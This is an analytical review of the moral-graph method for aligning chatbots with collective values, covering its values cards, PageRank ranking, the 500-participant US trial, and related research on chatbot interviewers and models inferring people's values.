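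A model then judges whether any of the neighbors expresses the same value as the new card. To match, two cards should be about equally detailed, and people following either card's list should pay attention to exactly the same things. The person behind each card should also feel that the other card fully captures what they care about, and both people should see any remaining difference as an oversight to correct. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. Otherwise the new card joins the pool.

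So the card a person approves may come from someone else's interview. This could explain why the woman's card mentions loyalty and blessing, though the paper does not say whether her card was new. Merging too many cards would credit people with values they don't quite hold, but merging too few would leave near-duplicates in the pool that split the later votes.

### Stories about becoming wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues describe several ways two values can fit together. They may apply in different situations. One may correct an error or omission in the other, which Taylor calls an epistemic gain. Or a third value may show how to balance them, for instance by specifying when honesty should come before tact.

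The idea of a balancing value comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In "All Things Considered", Chang asks how a person can conclude that one theory is better overall when it is simpler but its rival explains more. She answers that a more comprehensive value contains both considerations as parts and gives each its proper weight. A comprehensive value can still be specific, and *OpenAI x DFT* stresses that the arrows should not lead toward ever more general values.

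The team built its definition of "wiser" from these ideas. A person considers a new value wiser than an old one in some context if, after learning to choose by the new value, they no longer need the old one there. The new value either clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against other concerns.

Few people could apply that definition to two cards, so GPT-4 presents the comparison as a story. It first groups cards that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it writes down what both values are really about, what the person came to understand about the first, and how each attentional policy changed as a result. It then combines these answers into a short first-person story.

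In one published example, the cards are "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", and the context is a problem with motivation. The narrator used to stick to routines and felt exhausted. A chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, and the narrator realized that curiosity can bring the same growth with less strain. The program picks three such stories for each participant, based on their similarity to the participant's own value. The participant reads them and says whether each narrator became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure.

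In the paper, a majority is enough to create an arrow from the old value to the wiser one. *OpenAI x DFT* describes a stricter rule, under which the program drops an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way or if the answers have high entropy, meaning they are widely scattered. Entropy is about 0.47 bits when nine people out of ten give one answer and the tenth gives another, and it reaches its maximum of 2 bits when people spread evenly over the report's four kinds of answer.

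GPT-4 has a great deal of influence at this stage because it chooses which cards people compare and writes each story so that the change looks like a gain. One could easily write the reverse of the astronomy story, in which someone drifts from one enthusiasm to the next, finishes nothing, and learns the worth of discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway voters, and they suggest using real accounts from users' conversations in the future. A simpler check would be to write a story in each direction for every pair and show each version to half of the voters. If both versions won a majority, the votes would reflect GPT-4's writing skill.

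### The graph and its ranking

Klingefjord and colleagues define a moral graph as G = (S, C, U, V, E).

- S is the set of scenarios, the situations in which it is unclear how a model should behave. In the trial these were the three questions to ChatGPT.
- C is the set of contexts, short phrases that pick out what is morally important in a scenario, such as "When advising someone in distress". A language model writes them.
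- U is the set of users, meaning the participants.
- V is the set of values, in the form of merged cards.
- E is the set of edges, or arrows. Each one records that participants judged one value wiser than another in a particular context.

The organizers supply the scenarios and the participants, and the process produces the rest. Because the graph ranks values separately for each context, different values can apply at different points in a conversation. If someone who has asked for advice begins to panic, the model can switch to the value ranked highest for people in distress.

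The team ranks the cards with PageRank, an algorithm invented for ordering web pages. Suppose participants judge card A wiser than card B, and card D wiser than card A, in the same context. Counting direct votes would leave A and D tied at one each. PageRank puts D ahead because D was preferred to A, which was itself preferred to B.

Todd and Volić (2026) adapt the algorithm to elections in *BallotRank* and explain it as a random walk. A walker starts at any card and follows arrows, which run from the losing card to the winning one. At each step, the walker has an 85% chance of following an arrow and a 15% chance of jumping to a random card. The probability of following an arrow is called the damping parameter and is conventionally set to 0.85. A card's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run.

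With three cards, the random jumps give each card 0.15 ÷ 3, or 0.05. B passes its score to A, and A passes its score to D. Because no arrow leads out of D, a common convention is to share D's score equally among all three cards. This gives three equations:

- B = 0.05 + 0.85 × (D ÷ 3)
- A = 0.05 + 0.85 × (B + D ÷ 3)
- D = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A + D ÷ 3)

The solution is about 0.18 for B, 0.34 for A and 0.47 for D. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job. You could ask everyone to name the best person they know, then ask that person the same question, and keep going, instead of asking everyone in the world to vote for a candidate.

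But a card can reach the top on very little evidence. If participants judge a new card, F, wiser than D, then F takes first place with a score of about 0.37, even though nobody has compared it with A or B. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes a similar problem in sports. In a five-team round-robin tournament, a team whose only win is over one of the leaders can finish joint first under PageRank without damping, despite being joint last by number of wins. The remedy for a moral graph would be to compare the leading cards directly with more of their rivals before a developer uses them.

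### The case against averaging and voting

Klingefjord and colleagues reject three simpler methods: counting votes for each card, averaging the cards' embeddings, and looking for "bridging" values that very different people support. They argue that people's values depend on their circumstances, so someone who is single in a city may need different values from someone with a family of twelve. They also argue that values improve as people learn, and that an average would capture "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge."

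Edelman and Klingefjord illustrate this with a doctor who has an exceptional bedside manner. Few people would think to write a card describing how that doctor talks to a frightened patient, but many might recognize the approach as wiser than their own once they had read about it. The team also complains that voting on short comments rewards vague ones, citing "The AI should be fun", a statement from Collective Constitutional AI, which gathered its public input through Polis.

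These are good arguments against a single vote on general principles, but they don't rule out other kinds of voting. Organizers could hold a separate vote for each context. They could also let people read one another's answers first, as the Collective Dialogues team did, which would give the doctor's answer a chance to win. The moral graph also depends on votes, since participants' answers decide whether each arrow exists. It adds the indirect vote, in which support for A also counts toward D.

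### Do the votes carry over?

Indirect votes make sense only if judgments of wisdom are at least roughly transitive, meaning that if people judge value A wiser than B and B wiser than C, they would usually judge A wiser than C. "Beats" in rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper. Klingefjord and colleagues say they assume some transitivity. It seemed to hold for one step in their trial, and they call for more research.

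Edelman and Klingefjord defend the assumption with three imaginary participants. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Because Alice has accepted that Betty is wise about this subject, they argue, it is reasonable to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too. But Alice might like Betty's value because it is gentle with a frightened girl, while Betty prefers Carla's because it is frank about the medical facts. Alice could then find Carla's value cold. Edelman and Klingefjord proposed a setting that limits how far a vote carries along such a chain, which would reduce the problem but also lose some of the wisdom they hope to find.

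Some evidence supports them. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites recent research which found that people's moral judgments are transitive. But people in that research judged which of two wrongs was worse, not which of two values was wiser. Some philosophers doubt that even careful judgments have to be transitive. *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism*, a forum essay, draws on Larry Temkin's work to question whether all possible futures fit on a single transitive scale of value.

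A group's ranking can also be inconsistent even when each member's ranking is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three cards A, B, D from wisest to least wise, another ranks them B, D, A, and a third ranks them D, A, B. Two of the three people put A above B, two put B above D, and two put D above A, so the majority ranking is circular.

Pooling judgments can also produce a ranking that nobody holds. Wasson and colleagues gave five language models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. Only 13 of the 60 sets of answers fitted a mixture of consistent rankings. After the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five models passed the same test, but for three of them the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The subjects were models, not people, but the same problem could arise with any pooled judgments. In the moral-graph method,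 each participant judges only three stories. A graph without contradictions could still rank values in an order that no participant would accept as a whole.

### What "wiser" takes for granted

The question participants answer also depends on a view of ethics that not everyone shares. Taylor complains in *Explanation and Practical Reason* that moral skepticism has distorted modern ideas of how people reason about what to do. Klingefjord and colleagues draw on him to argue that a change of values can count as progress if the new value fixes something that was wrong or missing in the old one, even without an ultimate rule to measure the change against.

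The woman in the abortion interview measures progress by the Bible, while a utilitarian would measure it by how much good each value does. Either could read the story about astronomy and click yes, but they would be answering a different question from the one the team intended. The team admits that its stories make the intended reading of "wiser" more likely but do not guarantee it.

Balancing values are also disputed. In *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values*, Okapal challenges Chang's arguments that a single comprehensive value settles each choice. Chang's own account also fits awkwardly with a system of titled cards, because Chang says in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* that the values combining moral concerns with self-interest typically have no name, so people easily overlook them. A model that has to give every value a title and a tidy list may replace an unnamed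 value with a similar, more familiar one.

In some pairs of values, neither may be wiser. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang rejects the standard view that one thing must be better than another, worse, or equally good, and proposes a fourth relation, parity. The moral graph can allow for this by leaving out an arrow. In the parenting scenario, participants saw no wiser choice between igniting a child's curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. But PageRank still gives every card a score, so a developer who simply takes the highest-scoring card may be choosing between values that participants did not rank.

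### When people want incompatible things

Edelman and Klingefjord designed the method for problems with an answer that can satisfy everyone's main concerns. They warn against using it to decide which group should win a conflict. In such a conflict, they expect each group to call its own value wiser regardless of the story. The arrows would then form a cycle, such as A to B, B to D, and D back to A.

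PageRank can't rank the cards in a simple cycle like this, because each gets a third of the total score. Todd and Volić avoid this problem in elections by letting candidates with larger winning margins keep more of their score. In a moral graph, that would often let the larger group win, which Edelman and Klingefjord want to prevent. They recommend removing the arrows, erasing the related votes and sending the dispute to another procedure. The 2024 paper suggests separate personalized models or an ordinary vote. In the trial, the team found only one small cycle and ignored its arrows.

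A conflict does not always produce a cycle, though. Suppose a tenant asks ChatGPT how to delay an eviction, and 70 tenants and 30 landlords vote. The tenants judge that protecting people's homes is wiser than keeping agreements, and the landlords judge the opposite. Under the majority rule, the program draws one arrow, toward the tenants' card, and the graph looks the same as if everyone had agreed. The stricter rule in *OpenAI x DFT* would probably block the arrow, since 30% is a substantial minority. The choice of rule could therefore matter more than the search for cycles.

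Other conflicts never reach a vote. Edelman and Klingefjord built the interview to filter out group goals and keep only values that others can relate to. The woman in the abortion interview did not want ChatGPT to encourage Muslims in their faith, but a Muslim participant could reasonably want it to. Her card refers only to "the user's religious beliefs", so voters had no chance to disagree about this.

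## What did the moral-graph trial with 500 Americans show?

Several hundred Americans completed the moral-graph procedure in about 15 minutes each. Most liked it, and their combined judgments contained few contradictions. The trial is weaker evidence that the graph records what Americans agree on. It did not test how a model trained on the graph would behave, because the team had not trained one.

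### Who took part and what they made

The Meaning Alignment Institute, the group behind the method, recruited 500 people in 2023 through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid participants for studies. The sample matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each person completed an interview on one of three topics (abortion, a child's homework or the January 6 rioters' weapons), judged three stories and answered a survey. Klingefjord and colleagues produced a graph of 85 cards and 100 arrows.

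Some of the arrows are easy to agree with. One chain in *OpenAI x DFT* starts from ChatGPT's habit of listing different viewpoints as bullet points. Participants thought it wiser to help the user find a mentor or explore the options, and wiser still to help the user think critically about each view. They also preferred helping a confused person engage with the confusion over helping them follow their intuition.

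Others are more debatable. The woman from the abortion interview ended up with a card called "Religious Adherence". Under the winning card in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", ChatGPT should consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present the winning card as a further step away from ideology. But many believers think that scripture or a church should correct a person's conscience, so the card favors one side of an old religious argument.

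### What the satisfaction figures measure

| Share | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 97% | Participants who got as far as a values card |
| 95% | Participants who felt that their card, after merging, represented them well |
| 89.1% | Participants who felt well represented by the process |
| 89% | Participants who thought their card had a fair position in the graph |
| 75.2% | Participants who gained respect for the others |
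| 71% | Participants who said the process clarified their thinking |
| 70.3% | Participants who said they learned something about other people's values |

If all 500 people answered, chance could move most of these figures by only three or four points. What they measure is less clear.

The 97% is a completion rate and includes the woman in the abortion interview, whose published card left out the condition she had insisted on. The 89.1% probably comes from the survey question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care ..." The team counted a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale as agreement. The question covers both the card and the votes, so someone who liked their card but distrusted the stories had no good way to answer.

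A model rated how ideological each participant's opening answer sounded, and Klingefjord and colleagues found no correlation between these ratings and how satisfied participants said they were. They offer this as evidence that the graph is robust, meaning hard for a well-resourced outsider to influence. It is better evidence that the chatbot did not alienate people with strong opinions, which was a risk. Nobody tried to influence the graph during the trial, so its resistance to a campaign remains untested.

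The 89% is harder to interpret because the published descriptions of it differ. In the survey, participants saw their own card beside two neighboring cards, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and said whether their card's position was fair. The paper's abstract reports the result as 89% of participants thinking the final graph was fair. An appendix says that 89% of the people whose card lost endorsed the winning card over their own. Edelman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that 89% found both the process and its output fair.

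As described, the survey supports only the narrow claim that participants accepted their card's position. A participant can accept a place in the middle without agreeing that the card above is wiser. The display also made that place easier to accept because it showed each person a card ranked below their own.

*OpenAI x DFT* similarly overstates its finding about respect. Its summary says that 75% gained substantial respect for people "across the political divide", but the survey question was about other participants in general. The party breakdown is more informative. Democrats gained more respect than Republicans did, while Republicans endorsed their own values more strongly and were more likely to trust the process to produce a wise version of ChatGPT. The chatbot interview apparently didn't put conservatives off, even though a technology company paid for it.

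### How many people stand behind an arrow

Five hundred people judging three stories each produce at most 1,500 judgments. Across 100 arrows, that is an average of 15 per arrow, or fewer if some judgments went to pairs of cards that didn't get an arrow. If 10 out of 15 randomly chosen people said that a narrator became wiser, the share of all Americans who would say so could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%, so a vote of that size can't establish that most of the country agrees.

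The voters on each arrow were not a random sample either. The program matched stories to people's own values, so the arrows among the religious cards probably reflect the views of a small number of people who had already brought up religion. They may still be the right people to ask. Participants also picked their own question, and people with strong feelings about abortion may have been more likely to choose that one.

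This weakens the team's main political claim, that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on values. *OpenAI x DFT* reports many instances in which the two sides began with different values and agreed that a third was wiser than either. The team found these by searching its data for a Republican and a Democrat who had voted for different values but judged the same third value wiser. One such pair is enough for a match. If 60% of each party approved of a story, the search would find many pairs who agreed, but a search for pairs who disagreed would succeed too. Counting the yes and no votes by party for each arrow would settle whether the parties agreed, and someone could still do this because the team has released its data.

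Klingefjord and colleagues also conclude from the story votes that participants could assess claimed gains in wisdom. They therefore hope that an AI system wiser than any human could one day add arrows to the graph and that people could check them. To test whether participants had this ability, the team would have needed to include some stories in which the narrator plainly learns the wrong lesson and see whether participants rejected them. Without such stories, frequent agreement could come from careful readers or from readers who accept any well-told story.

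### Why the counts of disagreement differ

The first report and the later paper give different figures for how often participants disagreed. In October 2023, *OpenAI x DFT* counted 71 candidate arrows with enough votes to consider. The team dropped 2 of them, just under 3%, because people disagreed about the direction. In March 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues described 100 arrows and one small cycle, whose arrows they ignored. They also reported leaving conflicts between values unresolved about 4% of the time.

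Neither document reconciles the figures. The rule for accepting an arrow may partly explain the difference between 71 candidates and 100 accepted arrows from the same 500 people. The first report used the team's stricter rule, while the paper's rule requires only a majority, which would let more arrows through.

The figures also count different things. The 2 dropped arrows joined cards that participants ranked in both directions. They don't include any arrows the team removed because answers were widely scattered, and the team did not publish that number. A cycle can appear even if no pair of cards is contested. The paper doesn't give the small cycle's length, but if it had four arrows, they would make up about 4% of the graph.

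All of these rates are low, partly because GPT-4 chose the pairs and wrote every story as an improvement. The 4% measures disagreement over pairs that the model had picked as likely to fit together. Americans could disagree far more about how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

### Cards from other questions

A developer can't interview people about every situation a model will meet, so the values gathered in interviews would have to apply to new situations too. To test whether they do, the team showed participants cards from their own question and from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply to their own question. Participants chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the times they saw them, and cards from the other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalize.

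The same result could mean that the cards are too general to reflect differences between situations. "Be honest with the user" would suit all three questions but give a model little help with any of them. Participants did distinguish between cards, rejecting more than 60% of those they saw, which is evidence against an extreme version of this worry. However, the question a card came from made no difference to their choices.

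That result is odd, because the method assumes that values depend heavily on context. If they do, cards from people who had just spent ten minutes thinking about a frightened girl should suit her question better than cards from people who had been thinking about rioters' weapons.

The way the program chose the cards may explain this result. It collected 12 popular cards and 12 recent ones, then showed each person the 6 closest to their own value. People answering the abortion question would therefore seldom have seen a card about weapons that had no bearing on abortion. The test supports only the claim that, among cards resembling a person's own value, it doesn't matter which question they came from. Showing people randomly chosen cards would be a harder test. To find out whether the cards are too broad, the team could give several people the same card and two possible replies, and see whether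 they agree on which reply follows the card.

Klingefjord and colleagues also give a sample conversation in which one of them played a parent whose child does not want to take his Ritalin. At each turn, GPT-4 looked up relevant cards from the graph and wrote a reply based on them. This shows that a model can use the cards without any training. But one of the trial's three questions was already about a parent and an unwilling child, so the new situation was fairly similar. Also, only the researchers judged the replies.

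### Did expertise rise to the top?

Klingefjord and colleagues claim that their method can recognize expertise without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. For the abortion question, they counted women who had considered an abortion as experts. From the transcripts, a model identified 60 conversations in which the participant said they had had or considered one. These conversations produced 20 different values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which came from about 13 of the conversations (22%).

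The team then recalculated the rankings as it added arrows from more participants. Informed Autonomy climbed to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when the team ranked cards by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that indirect votes can reveal experience that a simple count would miss.

This result comes from one card in one graph, although the abstract says the process "often" produces it. The paper does not report what happened to the other 19 values from the same conversations, or how common Informed Autonomy was among participants without the experience. If the value was just as popular with them, its rise would have little to do with expertise.

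The women also disagreed with one another, since nearly four in five of the conversations led to a different card. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card probably also counts as an expert under the team's definition, but her card lost to the one about conscience.

The graph was also so sparse that a few votes could decide whether a card rose in PageRank. With 100 arrows among 85 cards, the average card had only two or three connections. The team could have checked this by adding the arrows in many random orders, or by removing a few and rerunning the ranking. It could also have tracked all 20 values. If most of them had risen, and similar values from less experienced people had not, the claim would be much stronger.

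Even then, the finding would depend on whether experience makes a person wise about a question. It often does, but people with the same experience can learn opposite lessons from it.

### The comparison with Polis

High satisfaction scores mean little on their own, because paid participants are often polite. The team therefore ran two comparison studies on Polis, each with 300 people recruited to match the US population in the same way. One repeated Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI study, using the instruction "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and 25 of the original opening statements. The other used the abortion question, with the first 25 chat responses from the team's own trial as opening statements.

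Participants in all three studies answered survey questions about legitimacy, such as whether they trusted the process and whether their submissions captured what they cared about. Klingefjord and colleagues report that the moral graph scored higher than Polis on every relevant question. Politeness toward researchers can't easily explain the difference, since the Polis participants had the same reason to be polite. The choice of subject can't be the whole explanation either, given the results of the second Polis study.

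But the groups differed in nearly everything else. Moral-graph participants talked with a chatbot for several minutes, and it thanked them and wrote a polished summary of their values. They then read cards and stories that GPT-4 had written to be sympathetic. Polis participants voted on other people's remarks, which in the abortion study began with unedited chat responses. Given these differences, the cards were very likely to earn more respect.

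So the comparison doesn't show which part of the method is worth paying for. That matters because each participant used about 35,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, while Polis needs no language model. One useful test would be to let Polis participants vote on finished values cards. Another would be to interview people and give them a card, but skip the stories and the ranking. If people in this second test were as satisfied as those who completed the full process, their satisfaction would be due to the interview and not the graph.

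Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure every part of legitimacy. They didn't ask whether participants thought the right people had been consulted. They also say that a full test would need to measure public opinion of models that follow the graph. *OpenAI x DFT* predicts that satisfaction will probably fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike.

### What happened to the trained model

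In March 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were fine-tuning a model on a new, larger moral graph and would soon know whether users preferred it. They had earlier planned to interview people around the world about 100 situations and wanted $50,000 to do so.

The larger graph seems to have come from a model rather than people. The Meaning Alignment Institute lists it on its *Research Applications* page as a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for fine-tuning an open model. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal, Klingefjord promised synthetic training data, an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper within four to six months. Klingefjord also warned that a graph might have to be bigger than expected to improve meaningfully on existing approaches. The proposal's final report says only that the money came from other sources.

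A model released in 2024 is a version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on synthetic conversations, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* page. To create these conversations, a model worked out what was important to pay attention to for each user question, then generated a reply that took this into account. The finished model labels parts of its replies with the value behind them. In the page's example, a sentence recommending extreme sports has a label about feeling fully alive.

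The labels apply one of the team's ideas by showing users which value a reply is supposed to follow. But the page mentions no interviews or votes, and it says that no paper accompanies the model. The institute had 78 crowd workers evaluate the replies, which they found more interesting and novel, but it did not consider this result conclusive. Because the model's training data contained a language model's ideas about what is wise, the model can't show whether the judgments of 500 Americans would improve a chatbot.

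Training a model on the real graph could also lead to over-optimization, in which the model pursues a measure so hard that it stops serving the measure's purpose. Klingefjord and colleagues expect their cards to be less prone to this because, they argue, the cards are closer to what people really care about than goals or preferences are. But somebody would still have to score how well each reply follows a card during training, and the model could learn to sound curious or caring in ways that please the scorer. The Ritalin conversation avoided this problem because GPT-4 only consulted the cards and was not trained to maximize a score.

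### Wider plans and no second trial

Edelman and colleagues went on to argue, in their 2025 paper on full-stack alignment, that companies, markets and governments, as well as AI models, need to fit what people value. They group the moral graph with other "thick models of value", which specify what can count as a value and how one value can improve on another. They suggest that moral graphs might eventually guide AI systems that negotiate on citizens' behalf when events move too fast for a vote.

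The paper adds no trial data and describes such models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It also lists as open questions whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI agent and whether the method can cope with larger, more diverse populations. Both questions would need good answers if an AI system were to negotiate for millions of citizens.

The posts on the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter page, which run to February 2026, include no replication outside the United States and no second trial with human participants. Klingefjord and colleagues had said that the interviews might work differently in Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The stories might also work differently, because readers are asked to approve of a person who outgrows an earlier value, and people who prize loyalty to tradition may see that as a loss.

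In the latest of those posts, *Model Integrity and Character*, Klingefjord welcomes Anthropic's 2026 constitution for describing in detail what honesty involves, much as a values card would. But Klingefjord objects that the document has no formal account of how values relate to one another or how to revise them, which makes it hard to trace a model's mistake to a particular value. A moral graph is meant to make that possible by linking each value to the interviews and votes behind it. The institute has not yet demonstrated this with a model trained on values from real interviews.

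## Do chatbots interview well, and do they sway the answers?

The moral graph, like any result built from chatbot interviews, can be no better than the interviews behind it. In experiments so far, chatbots have asked plenty of questions and kept people on the subject, but they have often failed to follow up on interesting answers. It is less clear whether they push people toward particular opinions. Researchers have mostly counted leading remarks or asked participants whether the interviewer seemed fair, and neither method shows whether anyone's answers changed.

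### A comparison with human interviewers

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human interviewers in text chats. University students answered questions about times they had needed help with their studies. The researchers randomly assigned each student to an AI interviewer or to one of two people with some training in interviewing, and analyzed 41 interviews. The AI and human interviewers used the same interview guide and chat window. Gårdhus and colleagues describe the same experiment in their paper on the AInterviewer platform, so the two papers count as one result.

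| Measure | AI interviewer (20 interviews) | Human interviewers (21 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of interview | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 31 | 14 |
| Average text from each student | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Average length of an answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Average time to produce the next question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
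| Average specificity, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Average relevance, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Questions skipped | 22, by five students | None |

The AI interviewer asked more than twice as many questions as the human interviewers and got about 65% more text from students in a similar amount of time. Much of this advantage comes from typing speed. The human interviewers took 39 seconds per question, so each student spent about nine minutes waiting, compared with a minute and a half for the AI interviewer. Most of that gap would disappear in a spoken interview. The researchers also capped the number of follow-ups, and seven of the AI interviews reached the maximum of 44 questions, so the average number of questions partly depends on the cap.

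Individual answers were shorter with the AI interviewer, but with so few students the difference could be due to chance. The same is true of specificity, or how much concrete detail an answer contained. Guven and colleagues can rule out a human advantage of more than about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, but not one of half a point, which would still be a worthwhile difference.

Only students in the AI group used the skip button. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, that students may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that the later follow-ups had become repetitive. Five people are too few to tell. Skipping isn't necessarily bad in an interview about values, because a person who feels obliged to answer may invent an opinion.

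The experiment provides little evidence about expert interviewers, because the two human interviewers were not experts, they had to type, and the guide gave them no time to build rapport. The AI interviewer, meanwhile, ran on a small open model far weaker than the leading models of 2026. On the first day it malfunctioned, repeating questions and, in one interview, producing long passages on an unrelated topic. The team threw out all four AI interviews from that day and revised the system. Researchers who run thousands of interviews in a weekend might not notice such a fault until afterward.

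### What separates better interviewers from worse

Chatbots can differ greatly even when they run on the same model. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) took five AI interviewers from earlier research and tested them on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of generative AI at work. They recruited 450 people, 30 for each combination of interviewer and topic. All five interviewers used the same model, so their instructions and the software around the model probably account for most of the differences.

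The interviewer that collected the most relevant material, LLMRoleplay, used basic interviewing techniques. It asked about every subtopic in its guide, told people clearly when it was moving to a new topic, and asked for more detail when an answer lacked it. For example, when one participant mentioned that older and younger Asian Americans tend to have different politics, it asked for one or two politicians, parties or policies on which they differ.

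Ivey and colleagues then read the interviews that participants had rated worst. The most common failure was repeated questions, especially from an interviewer called InterviewGPT when an answer was not full enough. One participant complained that this was "the sixth time you've asked me the same question". Repeating a question can also distort the results, because it suggests that the first answer was wrong, and a tired person may change it just to move on.

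Some people were uncomfortable discussing sensitive subjects such as discrimination, but instead of saying so in the conversation, they often used a button to report the question or left a note in the survey afterward. Pressing the button instructed the chatbot to change its line of questioning. If people only left a note, the chatbot had no sign of their discomfort and could keep probing. A human interviewer in the same room might have noticed a long pause or a change of tone.

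### Shallow questions, misheard words and tired typists

Earlier work had found that models struggle to ask one question at a time. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice chatbot interview 15 students about AI tools, then classified all 428 of its turns. Although instructed to ask one question at a time, the chatbot asked more than one in 28.7% of the turns that contained a question. Students often answered the first and forgot the rest.

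Only 4.9% of the chatbot's turns asked for an example or more detail. The true share is somewhat higher, because the team used a separate category for turns that combined a follow-up with another question. But bare acknowledgments made up 27.1% of turns, and students noticed the frequent remarks like "wow, that's interesting". They were more impressed when the chatbot paraphrased what they had said, which it did in 7% of turns.

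*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints from 66 software professionals and students in Brazil. Nine in ten felt comfortable with the interview, but 29% said that the questions were generic, 29% that the chatbot was not sensitive enough to their answers, and 27% that it did not go deep enough. Some people had to ask more than once before it changed language, and in one case it treated a cough as an answer. The researchers heard only from people who finished the interview, so these figures leave out anyone who gave up in frustration.

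Speech recognition makes other mistakes that are harder to spot. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review whose first three authors work for the company VKL Research, cites an average word error rate of about 10.9% for live transcription, compared with about 5% for the best systems overall. In a 600-word interview, that means about 65 wrong words instead of 30. A poll can catch many of these errors by comparing each answer with a list of valid options, but an open answer about values has no such list. If the software transcribes the bus driver's "shouldn't" as "should", it reverses her opinion. Transcribing the recording again later would correct the record, but the chatbot would already have based its next question on the mistake.

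Typing avoids these errors but tires people out. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, analyzed 571 AI interviews about migration policy in Germany. People who spoke averaged about 609 words, twice as many as those who typed, and typed answers became shorter after about ten exchanges. But many people assigned to speak dropped out, and when participants could choose, most preferred to type.

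Respondents who finished the interview were positive about the interviewer and said it captured their views much better than a standard survey did. But many would rather take the standard survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. A developer that wants to consult the same people every few months would need to account for this preference.

The interviews picked up differences the survey missed. Supporters of two German parties, the center-left SPD and the pro-business FDP, gave fairly similar average answers when the survey asked whether to make immigration easier or harder. In the interviews, though, social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about, compared with 9% for FDP supporters. Wuttke and colleagues treat such contrasts as illustrations, not national estimates. Still, they are a good reason to ask people to explain their answers, because a rule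 that satisfies one group's concerns might miss the other's.

### Can a model describe someone's values?

An interview can go smoothly and still produce a wrong account of the person. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how well a model could work out people's values from ordinary conversation. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that was instructed to behave like a curious friend but was not told to ask about values. They sent it an average of 159 messages each.

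Participants also completed a standard 57-item psychological questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale to measure 19 values, including achievement, tradition and care for nature. A model then used each person's chats to answer the same items on their behalf. It matched the person's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time.

This result is modest, because two people who picked numbers from one to six at random would come within one point of each other 44% of the time. Agreement by chance is even more likely when most people give high scores. On the value of developing one's own ideas, the model came within one point 75% of the time, but it scored only 0.01 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model probably predicted that everyone cares about this value, which is usually close to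 right but doesn't show how one person differs from another. It did best on humility, with a corrected score of 0.48.

Some of the model's errors came from treating silence as an opinion or reading too much into a detail. It concluded that one man did not care about being wealthy partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. Another man had answered "like me" (5 out of 6) to an item about wanting his country to be secure and stable, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. When he read the model's explanation, he said: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

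Yun and colleagues see his response as a sign that a fluent explanation can persuade people to abandon their own answers. The worry is reasonable, but the same man also said that the model sometimes understood his real position better than his own answers did. Two other participants realized from the explanations that they had misunderstood survey questions, so for them the change was an improvement. Researchers could test whether people are being persuaded or discovering their own views by having the model justify randomly chosen scores. If people accepted those explanations just as readily, their agreement would be weak evidence that an explanation reflected their real views.

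Another part of the study gives a hint of how people might respond. A model posing as the participant answered questions about wealth, community and personal matters. The participant then rated how closely each answer resembled them, without knowing what it was based on. On a scale from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"), answers based on the person's chats averaged 77%, and those based only on the questionnaire averaged 73%. Answers based on randomly chosen values still averaged 51%. Some participants gave these middling scores because the text was pleasant and general enough to suit almost anyone.

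By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values. But when they compared two charts of their values without knowing the source of either, 15 preferred the chart based on their own survey answers to the one based on the model's answers. So their general confidence in AI was a poor guide to how well it had described them. Similarly, 95% of moral-graph participants said that their values cards represented them, but this may not be a reliable measure of the cards' accuracy.

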